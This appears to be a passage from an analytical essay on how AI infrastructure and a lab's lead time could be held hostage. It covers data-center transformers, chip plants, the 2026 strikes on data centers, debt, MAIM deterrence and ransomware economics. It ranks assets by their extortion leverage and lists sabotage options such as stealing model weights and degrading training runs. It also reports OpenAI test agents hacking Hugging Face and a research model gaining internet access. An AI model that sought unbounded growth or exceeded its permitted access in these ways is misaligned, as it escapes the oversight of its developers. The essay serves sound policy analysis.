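An AI-based growth maximizer with the knowledge to rebuild a factory would still need electricity and computers to run. It could wait years to replace some of its equipment, even if it had the money, because few companies make these items and other buyers are already waiting for them. The equipment would still look fungible in its accounts, since every item has a price and any working unit would do the job.

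### Cost, time and blocked output

An owner can rank its assets using three numbers: the price of a replacement (*P*), the years it takes to get the replacement working (*T*), and the yearly earnings of everything that stands idle in the meantime (*B*). The loss is then

*L* = *P* + *B* × *T*

which is the replacement-cost cap with the waiting time written out.

A campus of data centers might earn $4 billion a year after running costs and draw its power through a $5 million transformer, a device that changes voltage, which takes two years to replace. Losing the transformer would cost the owner $8 billion in earnings plus $5 million for a new one, about 1,600 times the transformer's price. The transformer would be near the bottom of a list of the owner's property ranked by price, but an extortionist who could credibly threaten it could demand up to about $8 billion.

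The owner wouldn't get most of that output back later. A mine that closes for two years still has its ore, but chips go out of date whether or not anyone uses them.

The example is extreme. Real campuses usually have several transformers, and if the others could carry 70% of the load, the loss would fall to $2.4 billion. The owner might also move some chips to a site with spare power, or pay another customer for their place in the queue. If it paid $100 million for a transformer that was almost ready and had it running in three months, it would lose about $1.1 billion. An agent rich enough to own the campus could probably do this for one transformer, but it couldn't do it for two hundred, because paying to move up the queue doesn't make factories produce transformers any faster.

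Losses on the same campus don't simply add up. If the cooling system and the transformer fail together, the owner loses the same output only once and has to wait for whichever part takes longer to replace.

### Transformers and turbines

In the United States, two years would be a short wait for a large transformer. A Wood Mackenzie survey from the second quarter of 2025, reported by Power Magazine, found average waits of 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for generator step-up transformers, which raise the voltage of a power station's output. With those waits, the loss in the example would be about $10 billion and $11 billion respectively. By May 2026, the wait for high-capacity units had reached as much as four years, according to PwC analysts cited in ESS News' *US transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (2026). A four-year wait would bring the loss to $16 billion.

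Demand for transformers has grown much faster than the capacity to make them. American demand for generator step-up transformers rose by 274% between 2019 and 2025, partly because of data centers. Wood Mackenzie estimated that the supply of power transformers would fall 30% short of demand in 2025, and their price had risen by 77% since 2019. Manufacturers also tend to build the largest units to order for a particular site, so a spare from another site may not fit.

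Smaller equipment arrives sooner, with an average wait of 44 weeks for switchgear, which connects and disconnects circuits, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025). The consultancy also expected manufacturers to expand their transformer factories in the United States and Mexico, so waits may get shorter.

A campus could generate its own electricity instead, but large gas turbines are scarce too. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi make most of them, and by 2025 buyers were waiting several years. Smaller generators are easier to get but usually cost more to run. An owner who could keep half the campus running on them would halve the loss. German factories made a similar substitution when they lost Schweinfurt's ball bearings and used other types.

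### Chips and the machines that make them

Buyers of advanced chips have even fewer suppliers. TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips, including Nvidia's AI processors, mostly in Taiwan. It prints the finest circuit patterns with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. ASML sells a few dozen a year, at well over $100 million each. AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. Nearly all of it comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

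TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in May 2020 and began volume production there only in late 2024, even though it already knew how to build such a plant and had the American government's support. If a growth maximizer lost a $20 billion plant that earned $10 billion a year and took as long to replace as the Arizona plant took to build, it would lose $65 billion. That is only about three times the plant's price, but eight times the loss from the transformer.

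The two losses also differ in what stops. Without a transformer, working computers go dark. Without a chip plant, the computers keep running and the owner can't add more. A principal who already had enough computers could put up with that for a while, but an agent that wants only growth would be losing exactly what it wants. (A principal who is trying to keep up with such an agent needs new chips just as badly.)

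Losing one EUV machine usually disrupts production less than its price suggests, because a large plant has several and the others keep working. Losing a memory plant can be more disruptive, because processors are useless without memory and finished ones could sit unused even in distant countries.

### Staff and model weights

In 2023 TSMC blamed a delay at its Arizona chip factory on a shortage of skilled workers and sent experienced people from Taiwan to help. It could hire Americans with suitable degrees, but they hadn't spent years installing chipmaking equipment. A growth maximizer whose workers were all software and robots would avoid this problem. Until it had such a workforce, it would depend on a fairly small number of people who couldn't be replaced quickly, and a threat to them would endanger human lives as well as its output.

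Model weights, by contrast, can be replaced quickly if the owner has kept copies. These are the numbers a model learns in training, which may take an enormous data center months. But a model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up only 2 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. An owner with copies in ten countries could lose nine and still have the weights. Copying therefore cuts the hostage value of any one copy almost to zero, but it leaves the prize value unchanged and gives thieves ten places to steal the weights from.

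The table applies the ranking to these assets, with rough prices.

| Asset | Replacement price | Replacement time | What stops meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chip plant | $20 billion or more | About 4.5 years for TSMC's first in Arizona | Supply of new chips |
| High-bandwidth memory plant | Billions of dollars | Years | New AI processors that need the memory |
| Large transformer | Millions of dollars | 128 to 144 weeks on average in 2025; up to four years in 2026 | Anything it powers, perhaps a whole campus |
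| Large gas turbine | Tens of millions of dollars or more | Several years | On-site power |
| EUV machine | Well over $100 million | A year or more | Part of one chip plant's output |
| Specialist staff | Pay and training | Years, for experienced people | New plants and difficult repairs |
| Data center | Billions of dollars, mostly for chips | From four months to well over six | Its own computing, unless other sites take over |
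| Model weights | Almost nothing if a copy survives | Hours or days if computers are available | The model's work until a copy is running |

The four-month figure in the data center row comes from Elon Musk's company xAI, which in 2024 filled an empty factory in Memphis with 100,000 Nvidia processors in about that time. xAI could buy the chips and wasn't at war. Amazon's experience in the Persian Gulf was very different.

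### Data centers hit in 2026

In 2026 armies attacked data centers in the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine (Hall, *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets*, 2026). Amazon Web Services (AWS), the world's largest cloud computing provider, was the first company hit. In early March, Iranian drones struck two of its data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed near a third in Bahrain. AWS said the strikes damaged the buildings and disrupted their power, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). Fire-suppression systems then caused water damage, according to Mint's *Decoded*.

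On April 30, Amazon expected recovery in the Emirates to take several months, and 37 services there were still disrupted (Khaleej Times, *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months*, 2026). More than six months after the strikes, the company still had no recovery date for the Emirates or Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* reports that Amazon promised customers an update on the Emirates "in the coming months" and one on Bahrain early in 2027.

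In September AWS said it could not restore data that customers had kept only in Bahrain or only in one of its three zones in the Emirates (Markovic 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*). Most customers had moved elsewhere by using backups or copying data they could still reach. Files are easy to replace only if someone has already copied them. A growth maximizer that kept its only set of weights in one building would have to train the model again if that building were destroyed.

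Amazon had plenty of money. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) puts its planned infrastructure spending for the year at $220 billion. But the six months may not show how long the equipment takes to replace, because the fighting continued. In July, Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had destroyed Amazon's site in Bahrain with cruise missiles, though nobody had independently verified the claim when *Iran's IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* (Altawell, 2026) reported it. A company has little reason to install new servers at a site that may be hit again, just as the owner of a plant like Leuna has little reason to keep rebuilding it.

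In October, Ukrainian drones struck three data centers belonging to Yandex, often described as Russia's Google. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* describes this as retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukraine's own data centers. The Kaluga site had opened only in 2023, with more than 3,800 server racks and 63 megawatts of power. Yandex said several of its modules were completely out of operation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*.

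The Yandex sites housed three supercomputers built from Nvidia's A100 processors. American export controls make such chips hard for Russia to get, even though the A100 dates from 2020 and Nvidia has since released much better ones. In mid-October two of the three sites were still offline, according to mitk.am's *Ինչու են տվյալների կենտրոնների վրա Ուկրաինայի կողմից հարվածները իրական խնդիր* (2026), an Armenian news article. Oleg Shakirov, a cyber policy researcher quoted in the article, expected the equipment to be hard to replace because Russia has to import most of it, sanctions are in force and global demand is high. He also said that nobody really knew how bad the damage was.

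Replacement time depends partly on who is willing to sell. An American company could replace an A100 with something better, while a Russian company such as Yandex might have to smuggle in a replacement. A growth maximizer that had made enemies of Taiwan, the Netherlands and the United States would be in a similar position, however much money it had, unless it built its own chip industry.

### Borrowing to rebuild

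So far we have assumed that the owner can pay for repairs. An owner with large debts may need to borrow for them just when lenders are most worried. Suppose an owner has assets of 100 and debts of 60, and its lenders insist that debt stay at or below 65% of assets. An attack destroys assets of 10, which raises debt to about 67% of the remaining 90. The owner can't borrow to rebuild, and has to sell another 4.3 of assets and repay debt with the proceeds to get back to the limit. An owner with the same assets and no debt could borrow the 10 immediately.

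A growth maximizer has a strong reason to get into this position. If its capital grows at 25% a year and it can borrow at 8%, every 100 it borrows leaves it 17 better off after a year. An agent that cared only about growth and expected no attacks would borrow as much as it could.

The companies building AI infrastructure in 2026 have borrowed heavily, though for ordinary commercial reasons. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) cites industry estimates that spending could exceed $5 trillion over five years, about half of it from outside the companies, mostly as debt. A year later the Bank estimated that the largest cloud companies would issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), that is more than double the previous year's figure and about 8% of all bonds from companies with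 good credit ratings.

The Bank put the large cloud companies' total financial exposure to AI above $4 trillion, according to Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026). Besides their debts, these companies have commitments that don't appear on their balance sheets. A company that has already promised money to builders and landlords can't spend that money on repairs unless it borrows more or breaks a promise.

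The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that stress in one area was increasingly likely to spread to another. Financing is circular when, for example, a chip maker helps fund the companies that buy its chips. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) added that this makes it hard to tell how much real demand exists. Some private lenders had already become choosier about which data centers they would finance.

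Both central banks were mainly worried that AI companies would earn less than investors expect, but an attack could have a similar effect. The Bank noted that trouble at one firm can affect borrowing terms for similar projects. If lenders decided after an attack that every large data center was a target, they might charge more to finance even the undamaged ones. Insurance might not help much, because ordinary property policies usually exclude acts of war.

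Still, this had not happened by November 2026. Major share indices had fallen by about 4% to 6% over three months, but The Business Times' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* reports that effects on other markets had been limited. Amazon continued with its spending plans after losing most of its computing in Bahrain. Credit is more likely to be the obstacle for an agent that has large debts and no other business, or that loses a large share of its assets in an attack.

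### Spares, dispersal and shared exposure

The owner of the transformer in the first example could easily reduce the potential loss by buying a second one and storing it somewhere else. If the spare took two months to install, the owner would lose about $670 million in output instead of $8 billion. A $5 million spare would therefore be worth buying even if the chance of needing it were only 1 in 1,500. An owner who could lose 1,600 times the price of a part has probably planned badly, and a capable growth maximizer would probably correct that mistake soon.

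A chip plant is harder to protect. Building a second $20 billion plant and keeping it idle as a spare would be worthwhile only if the chance of losing the first was at least about 30%. In practice the owner would run both plants, so losing one would halve its output. The bottlenecks that remain after sensible planning are therefore likely to be the facilities that are expensive to duplicate.

Stockpiles can also help other buyers eventually. In 2022 and 2023, American utilities stockpiled the small transformers that sit on top of poles. According to Wood Mackenzie's *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US*, this later reduced demand enough for manufacturers to shorten their delivery times. The stockpiling presumably made the queue longer while the utilities were buying.

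Dispersal worked well for MiroHost, a Ukrainian web-hosting company. A Russian attack destroyed its Kyiv data center on September 23, 2026, but affected only about one customer in twenty. MiroHost had already reserved enough computing capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia to take over, Stokel-Walker explains in *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів*. Dispersal is easier for websites than for training a large AI model, which needs thousands of processors that can exchange data very quickly.

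Operators can also protect sites by putting screens around generators and ventilation equipment. Officials in the Emirates have talked about building data centers underground, which would cost more.

All of this slows growth. If a growth maximizer kept 5% of its capital idle as spares, its annual growth rate would fall from 25% to 23.75%, and after ten years it would be about 10% smaller than a rival that had kept no spares and never needed them.

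A human-centered principal would face the same choices, because its AI systems would run on the same kinds of chips and transformers. When both sides depend on one supplier, neither can easily use it against the other. If destroying a chip plant would cause each side a loss of 100, the threat ratio is 1, and by Baumann's rule no demand is worth making. But if one side has stored enough chips to reduce its own loss to 20, the ratio for its threats rises to 5, so stockpiles can make their owner more dangerous to others as well as less vulnerable to threats.

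The principal may also lose more than computing. The strikes on AWS caused outages in banking and payments, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, and the strikes on Yandex delayed food deliveries in Russia. A transformer that powers a growth maximizer's campus supports only the maximizer's output, but one in the principal's city may also supply a hospital. The hospital has generators for a power cut but probably couldn't rely on them for two years.

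## Whether lost lead time can be recovered

Lead time is how far ahead of its rivals an agent is, so it depends on their progress as well as its own. A company that loses a data center can buy another when its turn in the queue comes, but if a rival overtakes it during the wait, the company can't buy back its lead.

If an agent with a six-month lead over a rival has to stop work for a month while the rival carries on, its lead falls to five months. If both then move at the same speed, after ten years the lead will still be five months. To win back the lost month, the agent has to move faster than the rival. This takes ten months if it is 10% faster and one month if it is twice as fast. Money helps only if it buys speed that the rival can't also buy, and equipment that takes years to arrive won't add much speed soon.

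The agent could instead slow the rival down, or persuade it to stop for a month too. If everyone stops for the same month, every lead stays as it was.

### Delay without rivals

An agent with no rivals has no lead to lose, but it may still lose something by delaying. Bostrom (2003) estimated this loss in *Astronomical Waste*. He imagined people settling the ten trillion stars of the Virgo Supercluster, which contains our galaxy, and using each star's energy to run computers that simulate human minds. Every second of delay would then lose about 10<sup>29</sup> potential lives. If only biological humans count, at ten billion per star, the loss is still more than ten trillion potential lives a second.

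Bostrom concluded that utilitarians who want as many good lives as possible should put safety before speed, because galaxies last for billions of years. If the stars remain usable for a billion years, a delay of ten million years wastes 1% of that time, which is no worse than a one-percentage-point risk of never settling them. A ten-year delay wastes one part in a hundred million. Christiano has likewise remarked that our choices might shift space colonization by decades, whereas astronomical events take far longer.

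A patient growth maximizer should reason the same way. To prevent a ten-year delay, it should give up at most a hundred-millionth of what it expects to own. If it expects to own ten trillion stars, that is 100,000 stars, but it could only promise them because it doesn't own them yet. Carlsmith's locusts are less patient, so delay hurts them even when nobody is chasing them.

People may also be less patient than the growth maximizer. Bostrom considered a version of utilitarianism mainly concerned with people who already exist or will exist anyway. Its followers want today's people to live long enough to benefit from advanced technology, which might include a cure for ageing. A little over 60 million people die each year, about 0.75% of everyone alive. If the technology would save everyone still living when it arrived, reducing extinction risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of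 only about sixteen months, not ten million years.

### Delay in a race

When an agent has a rival, how much it loses from a delay depends on how the competitors divide the prize. If two equal agents grow at 25% a year and end up with shares proportional to their capital, a one-month halt in one agent's growth cuts its share from 50% to about 49.5%. The loss is small, but as permanent as the loss of market share after the attack in the earlier example.

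A race in which the first to build a decisive technology takes everything is much more dangerous. Suppose the leader thinks its lead is equally likely to be any length up to twelve months. A one-month halt gives the rival one chance in twelve of finishing first, so a growth maximizer with wealth of 1,000 at stake should pay up to 83 to avoid it. If the leader knew its lead was exactly six months, it would pay nothing to avoid a one-month halt, because only a halt of more than six months would make it lose. An extortionist who can cause only short delays therefore profits when the leader doesn't know how close its rivals are.

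### What six months are worth

The evaluation group METR measures AI progress by a model's time horizon. Researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and test the model on the same tasks. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* explains that the researchers fit a curve relating the model's success rate to the time people needed. The time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

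Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, with public models reaching up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. If every developer kept up this pace, a lead of *m* months would multiply the leader's time horizon by

2<sup>*m*/3.6</sup>

A six-month lead would give the leader's model a horizon about 3.2 times as long as its rival's. If the leader's model had a horizon of 27 hours, the rival's would be about 8.5 hours. A one-month halt would reduce this advantage by a factor of about 1.2.

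The doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error of 10% would put the value of six months between about 2.9 and 3.6. The horizons were less certain, and one kind of error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

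It is harder to say how much power a factor of 3.2 brings. Fithian (2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Equal factors may therefore reflect very different amounts of progress. Witkin points out that none of the tasks in METR's original study involved competing or coordinating with other agents, which is a serious gap for predicting who would win a conflict. Time horizons also don't measure how many copies of a model its owner can run.

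Models also do less well in everyday research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's benchmark badly overstates what AI can do in real work. But OpenAI's success rate on the shorter tasks had doubled since March, so a company that stood still from March to October would have missed a lot of practical progress too.

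METR has also given models tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If a race depends on choosing the right research direction, six months of progress at coding may be a smaller advantage than it looks.

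### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed a theory of deterrence that depends on a leader's progress being vulnerable. They argue that a state should fear a rival's attempt to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all mental work, because the rival will either lose control of the AI and endanger everyone or keep control and be able to dominate everyone else.

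Other states would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished, and a state that expected this would be reluctant to start. Hendrycks and his coauthors call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and think it already describes the situation of the AI superpowers. They set out a ladder of possible actions, from the least to the most aggressive:

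- spying on developers' phones, workplace messages and buildings
- stealing model weights, secretly degrading training runs or making processors fail more often
- open cyberattacks on data centers or their power plants
- physical attacks on the same targets
- wider hostilities, including threats to assets that have nothing to do with AI

They are especially worried about an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI researchers, all copies of one system, design the next generation of AI. If this made progress ten times faster, a developer could do a decade's work in a year. A month of sabotage would then set it back by as much progress as it would normally make in ten months.

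OpenAI's *Research acceleration* hints at how much a developer might give up to avoid losing even part of that speed. The company surveyed its researchers about a hypothetical trade, asking what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff.

MAIM resembles extortion because one side uses a threat to get a concession, such as restraint or the right to inspect data centers. But a kidnapper usually gains nothing by killing a hostage, whereas a state that destroys a rival's lead gets something it wanted. This makes the state's threat easier to believe, but it also makes it harder to believe the state's promise to hold back if the rival complies.

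In the winner-takes-all example, a rival that halted the leader for a month would gain a chance worth 83. If it would lose 30 to retaliation, its net gain would be 53, so it should accept no less than that to call off the attack. The leader should give up no more than 83 to prevent it. By Baumann's definition, this is closer to a trade than to extortion, since attacking was already in the rival's interest. An outsider that could cause the same halt would gain nothing from the attack itself, so it might settle for less but would have more trouble making the leader believe the threat.

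### Could sabotage keep the peace?

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in 2025 that deterrence of this kind has an observability problem. A state has to know how close its rival is to superintelligence, and counting data centers may not be enough, because satellite photographs don't show better algorithms. An overestimate may lead the state to attack a data center that was only running chatbots, and an underestimate may lead it to act too late.

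Hendrycks and colleagues partly anticipated this. They think one undiscovered flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, the workplace messaging service, would be enough to spy on most AI companies. They also recommend inspections, perhaps by AI systems that would report whether a site was following the rules without revealing its secrets.

Recent attempts to measure progress suggest that Arnold has a point. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed basing shared safety limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news article, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki admits that the scores are hard to compare between labs and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's scores because the company tests its models on private code. Hostile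 governments would have even more reason to distrust each other's figures.

The forecaster Peter Wildeford and others have questioned the comparison with nuclear weapons. Nobody can undo a nuclear strike on a city, but a developer can restore a corrupted training run from a backup. Sabotage might therefore delay a project by only a few weeks. Hendrycks and colleagues don't need a delay of decades, since they want the standoff to postpone superintelligence while states work out how to verify each other's promises. A state could also keep attacking, as the Allies did at Leuna, though each attack would give the other side another reason to hit back.

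A physical attack on a nuclear power's data center could start a much larger war. Hendrycks and colleagues expect cyberattacks to make such attacks unnecessary, and want rivals to clarify the escalation ladder in advance so that neither mistakes a limited attack for the start of a larger one. They also doubt that a leading state could protect its data centers by putting them underground. Building underground could take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could sabotage the site during construction.

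Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered the critics more generally in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, arguing that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage. They expect that states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and argue that the right measures could make the standoff more stable. This is a good reason to prepare for such threats, but it doesn't show that they would work. A state that misjudges its rival's progress may threaten the wrong project or make its threat too late.

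The attacks on data centers in 2026 don't show that a state at peace would strike one to hold back a rival's research, because the armies involved were already at war.

### Leads that fade and return

A leader has less to fear from a threat to its lead if the lead will soon disappear anyway. SmarterX's *OpenAI pauses frontier AI training* gives an expected lag of six to twelve months before open models, which anyone can download, match the best closed ones. A leader that stops improving might therefore lose its whole advantage within a year even if nobody attacks it.

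A follower's reliance on copying can also help a leader recover from a halt. For example, a leader might make a month's progress every month, while a follower working alone would make only half a month's. Copying adds a tenth of a month's progress to the follower's monthly rate for each month it is behind, because a larger gap leaves it more to copy. The lead settles at five months, where both move at the same speed. If the leader stops for a month, its lead drops to about four months. The follower then has less to copy and slows to about 0.9 months' progress a month, so the leader starts to pull away again and regains half of the lost month in about seven months.

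In this example, the lead recovers without extra spending, so a threat to halt the leader for a month is worth less than if the loss were permanent. But if the follower can reach a decisive technology while the gap is small, the recovery comes too late. If the follower doesn't copy at all, the leader never gets the month back unless it speeds up.

A leader's own AI might provide the extra speed. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR reviewed internal data at Anthropic and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI use. A company that sped up this much could soon recover a lost month of lead time, unless its rivals' AI helped them just as much.

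Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, explaining that the evidence could speed up other developers. Secrecy slows copying, so a lead lasts longer. In the example with the follower, secrecy would also make a lost month take longer to recover.

### The pauses at OpenAI

OpenAI voluntarily gave up some time in 2026. In July, agents it was testing hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In August, the company found early signs that its upcoming Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and it promised to slow development until it had the right safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this may have been the first time a leading lab committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns.

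OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful behavior) on the latest models the company planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. The company reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored, and unlike the pause, this overhead is ongoing.

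OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. Training resumed without internet access, as Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports. If all of OpenAI's progress had stopped for the 25 days of the two pauses, METR's doubling time implies that the time horizon would be about 15% shorter than without them. The real effect is harder to estimate because some research continued during the pauses and some work stayed on hold afterward.

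Anthropic did not join the August pause. It argued that its own safeguards were good enough, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. InfoCom reports that Anthropic has since said it delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by six weeks for new advanced models, but that the delay was unrelated to a security incident. OpenAI still seems to be competitive. In December, the blogger thezvi called OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model in *AI #197*, though thezvi still mostly used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

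OpenAI chose when to stop and for how long, and it stopped because carrying on seemed dangerous, not because someone was extorting it. This doesn't show that the company would accept a month's delay if threatened. But a developer that will lose several weeks to improve its safeguards probably doesn't think a few weeks will decide the whole race, so the winner-takes-all example may exaggerate how much someone could extract by threatening a short delay.

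OpenAI thought the pauses put it at a competitive disadvantage, and it complained that it had to decide on them without knowing whether other labs had comparable standards. It now wants common standards so that more cautious companies don't fall behind.

### What a lead is worth to a human-centered principal

Once its people are safe and have plenty, a human-centered principal needn't mind if a rival reaches the next galaxy first. It also has good reasons to spend time on other things, such as checking that its AI systems still obey it. A growth maximizer has to check its machines too, since disobedient machines might stop growing, but it wouldn't accept a delay merely to protect bystanders.

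The principal may still need a lead to keep its people safe. In the winner-takes-all race, a one-month halt carries a one-in-twelve chance of losing, so the growth maximizer, with wealth of 1,000, should pay up to 83 to avoid it. A principal with the same wealth should pay up to 500 if the rival would also destroy a town that the principal values as much as wealth of 5,000, because it would then lose the equivalent of 6,000.

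The principal's choice therefore depends heavily on what the rival would do after winning. If the rival would leave the town alone, and the principal would still be comfortable in second place, the principal should refuse to risk the town for a lead. It might pay a good deal of capital to avoid the risk of becoming poor, as risk-averse people do, but it shouldn't sacrifice anyone's life. A growth maximizer would sacrifice the town whenever it valued the extra time more.

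A threatener can also demand that its target give up its lead. The top rung of the MAIM escalation ladder includes threats to assets unrelated to AI, and a principal might stop a training run to save a town even if its data centers were safe. A growth maximizer would not value a town for its own sake, so the threatener would have to find something whose loss would set back the maximizer's growth more than stopping the run would.

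If the race is between two human-centered principals, both might welcome a shared halt, since they could use the time to make their AI safer. A locust-like growth maximizer would lose growth in any halt, even if its rival stopped too, so it would agree only if it gained something else in return. A principal racing against such an agent may have to keep racing even when it would much rather stop.

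## What ransom cases show about replaceable and irreplaceable targets

If replaceable assets make their owner harder to extort, victims who can replace what a criminal threatens should pay less often or pay smaller ransoms. The closest thing to a test of this is ransomware, malicious software that encrypts a victim's files, making them unreadable without a key that the attackers offer to sell. A company with a good backup can restore the files itself, but without one it may lose them for good.

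### How backups lower the ransom

Laszka, Farhang and Grossklags (2017), in *On the Economics of Ransomware*, modeled the contest as a game. Each organization chooses how much effort, *b*, to put into backups. At the same time, an attacker chooses how hard to attack and what ransom, *r*, to demand. The attacker then breaks into some of the organizations, and each victim decides whether to pay. A victim that refuses loses data worth *L*/*b*, because more frequent backups leave less work to redo. It should therefore pay only if

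*r* ≤ *L*/*b*

The replacement-cost cap applies here too, and a company that doubles its backup effort halves the most it should pay. The model assumes that the interruption to business costs the same whether the victim pays or restores its own files. In practice, restoring can be slow, so a company with perfect backups might still pay to reopen sooner.

Backups can also discourage attacks. In the paper's main numerical example, which has 100 organizations, each would pay a ransom of up to about 2.4 if it backed up only enough to guard against ordinary computer failures. If all of them put 36% more effort into backups, the most each would pay would fall to about 1.7, and the attacker could no longer cover its costs. But no organization has much reason to improve its backups alone. One that expects to pay the ransom anyway gains nothing against ransomware from better backups, so it skimps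 on them, and the attacks continue. Laszka and colleagues found a range of backup costs at which all the organizations would be better off if they coordinated to deter the attacker.

The paper also examines two groups of organizations facing the same attacker. When one group's data became more valuable, that group did worse and the other did better, because the attacker shifted its efforts to the more valuable data. A growth maximizer might likewise be safer in a world that also contains human-centered principals, since an extortionist with limited time would rather threaten a town than the maximizer's replaceable warehouses.

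### Dutch companies with and without backups

The best data on whether backups work this way come from the Netherlands. In *Ransomware Economics*, Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues combined attacks reported to the Dutch police between 2019 and 2022 with cases from a company that helps victims recover. After removing duplicates, failed attacks and attacks on individuals, they had 481 cases. They knew what the victim had paid, if anything, in 430 of these, and about 28% of those victims had paid. The table leaves out cases with no information about backups.

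| State of the backups | Victims | Share that paid | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 104 | 27% | €51,000 |
| Had them, but couldn't recover any data | 78 | 58% | €361,000 |
| Recovered some data | 87 | 28% | €488,000 |
| Recovered everything | 122 | 11% | €1,513,000 |

As the first view predicts, companies whose backups failed paid the ransom about five times as often as companies whose backups worked. But companies with no backups paid only about half as often as those whose backups failed. Meurs and colleagues suggest that companies with valuable data are more likely to back it up. Companies without backups may therefore have valued their files less.

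The fairest comparison is between companies whose backups worked and companies whose backups didn't. Attackers look for backups and delete them, so which group a company falls into depends partly on luck. It also depends on how well the company runs its computers, and a company that runs them well might have refused to pay the ransom for other reasons.

To separate these influences, Meurs and colleagues used a two-step statistical model on the 382 cases with complete information. The first step estimates whether a victim pays, and the second estimates how much. After they accounted for revenue, insurance, data theft and outside help, fully recoverable backups still cut the odds of payment by about 96%, and partly recoverable backups cut them by a little over half.

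Victims who could replace their files paid less often, but backups had no clear effect on the size of the payment. The average of €1.5 million in the bottom row comes from only 13 companies, and a few large ones may account for most of it. Victims who paid despite having backups presumably had some other reason that the backup didn't help with, such as speed or secrecy.

Insurance had the opposite pattern. It made no clear difference to whether a victim paid, but insured victims who paid handed over about 2.7 times as much. Data theft didn't clearly affect the decision to pay either, and it multiplied the payment by about 4.4. (The paper's abstract gives 5.5, which doesn't match its own results.)

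*The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2025) examines the same 481 attacks, along with transcripts of 237 negotiations with 23 criminal groups. Victims with fully recoverable backups were much less likely to start negotiating. Those without good backups were also more exposed after they paid. At least 9 of the 119 victims who paid then received another demand, and almost all of those had no usable backups. One company paid €10,000, and the attackers then said that this was the price per server and that the full bill was about €1.3 million. The company refused, although recovering without the attackers' help cost it between €2.5 million and €3.5 million.

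This company should have paid according to the replacement-cost cap. But the cap applies only if payment ends the threat, and the company had just learned that paying might not end it.

### Payment rates in 2025

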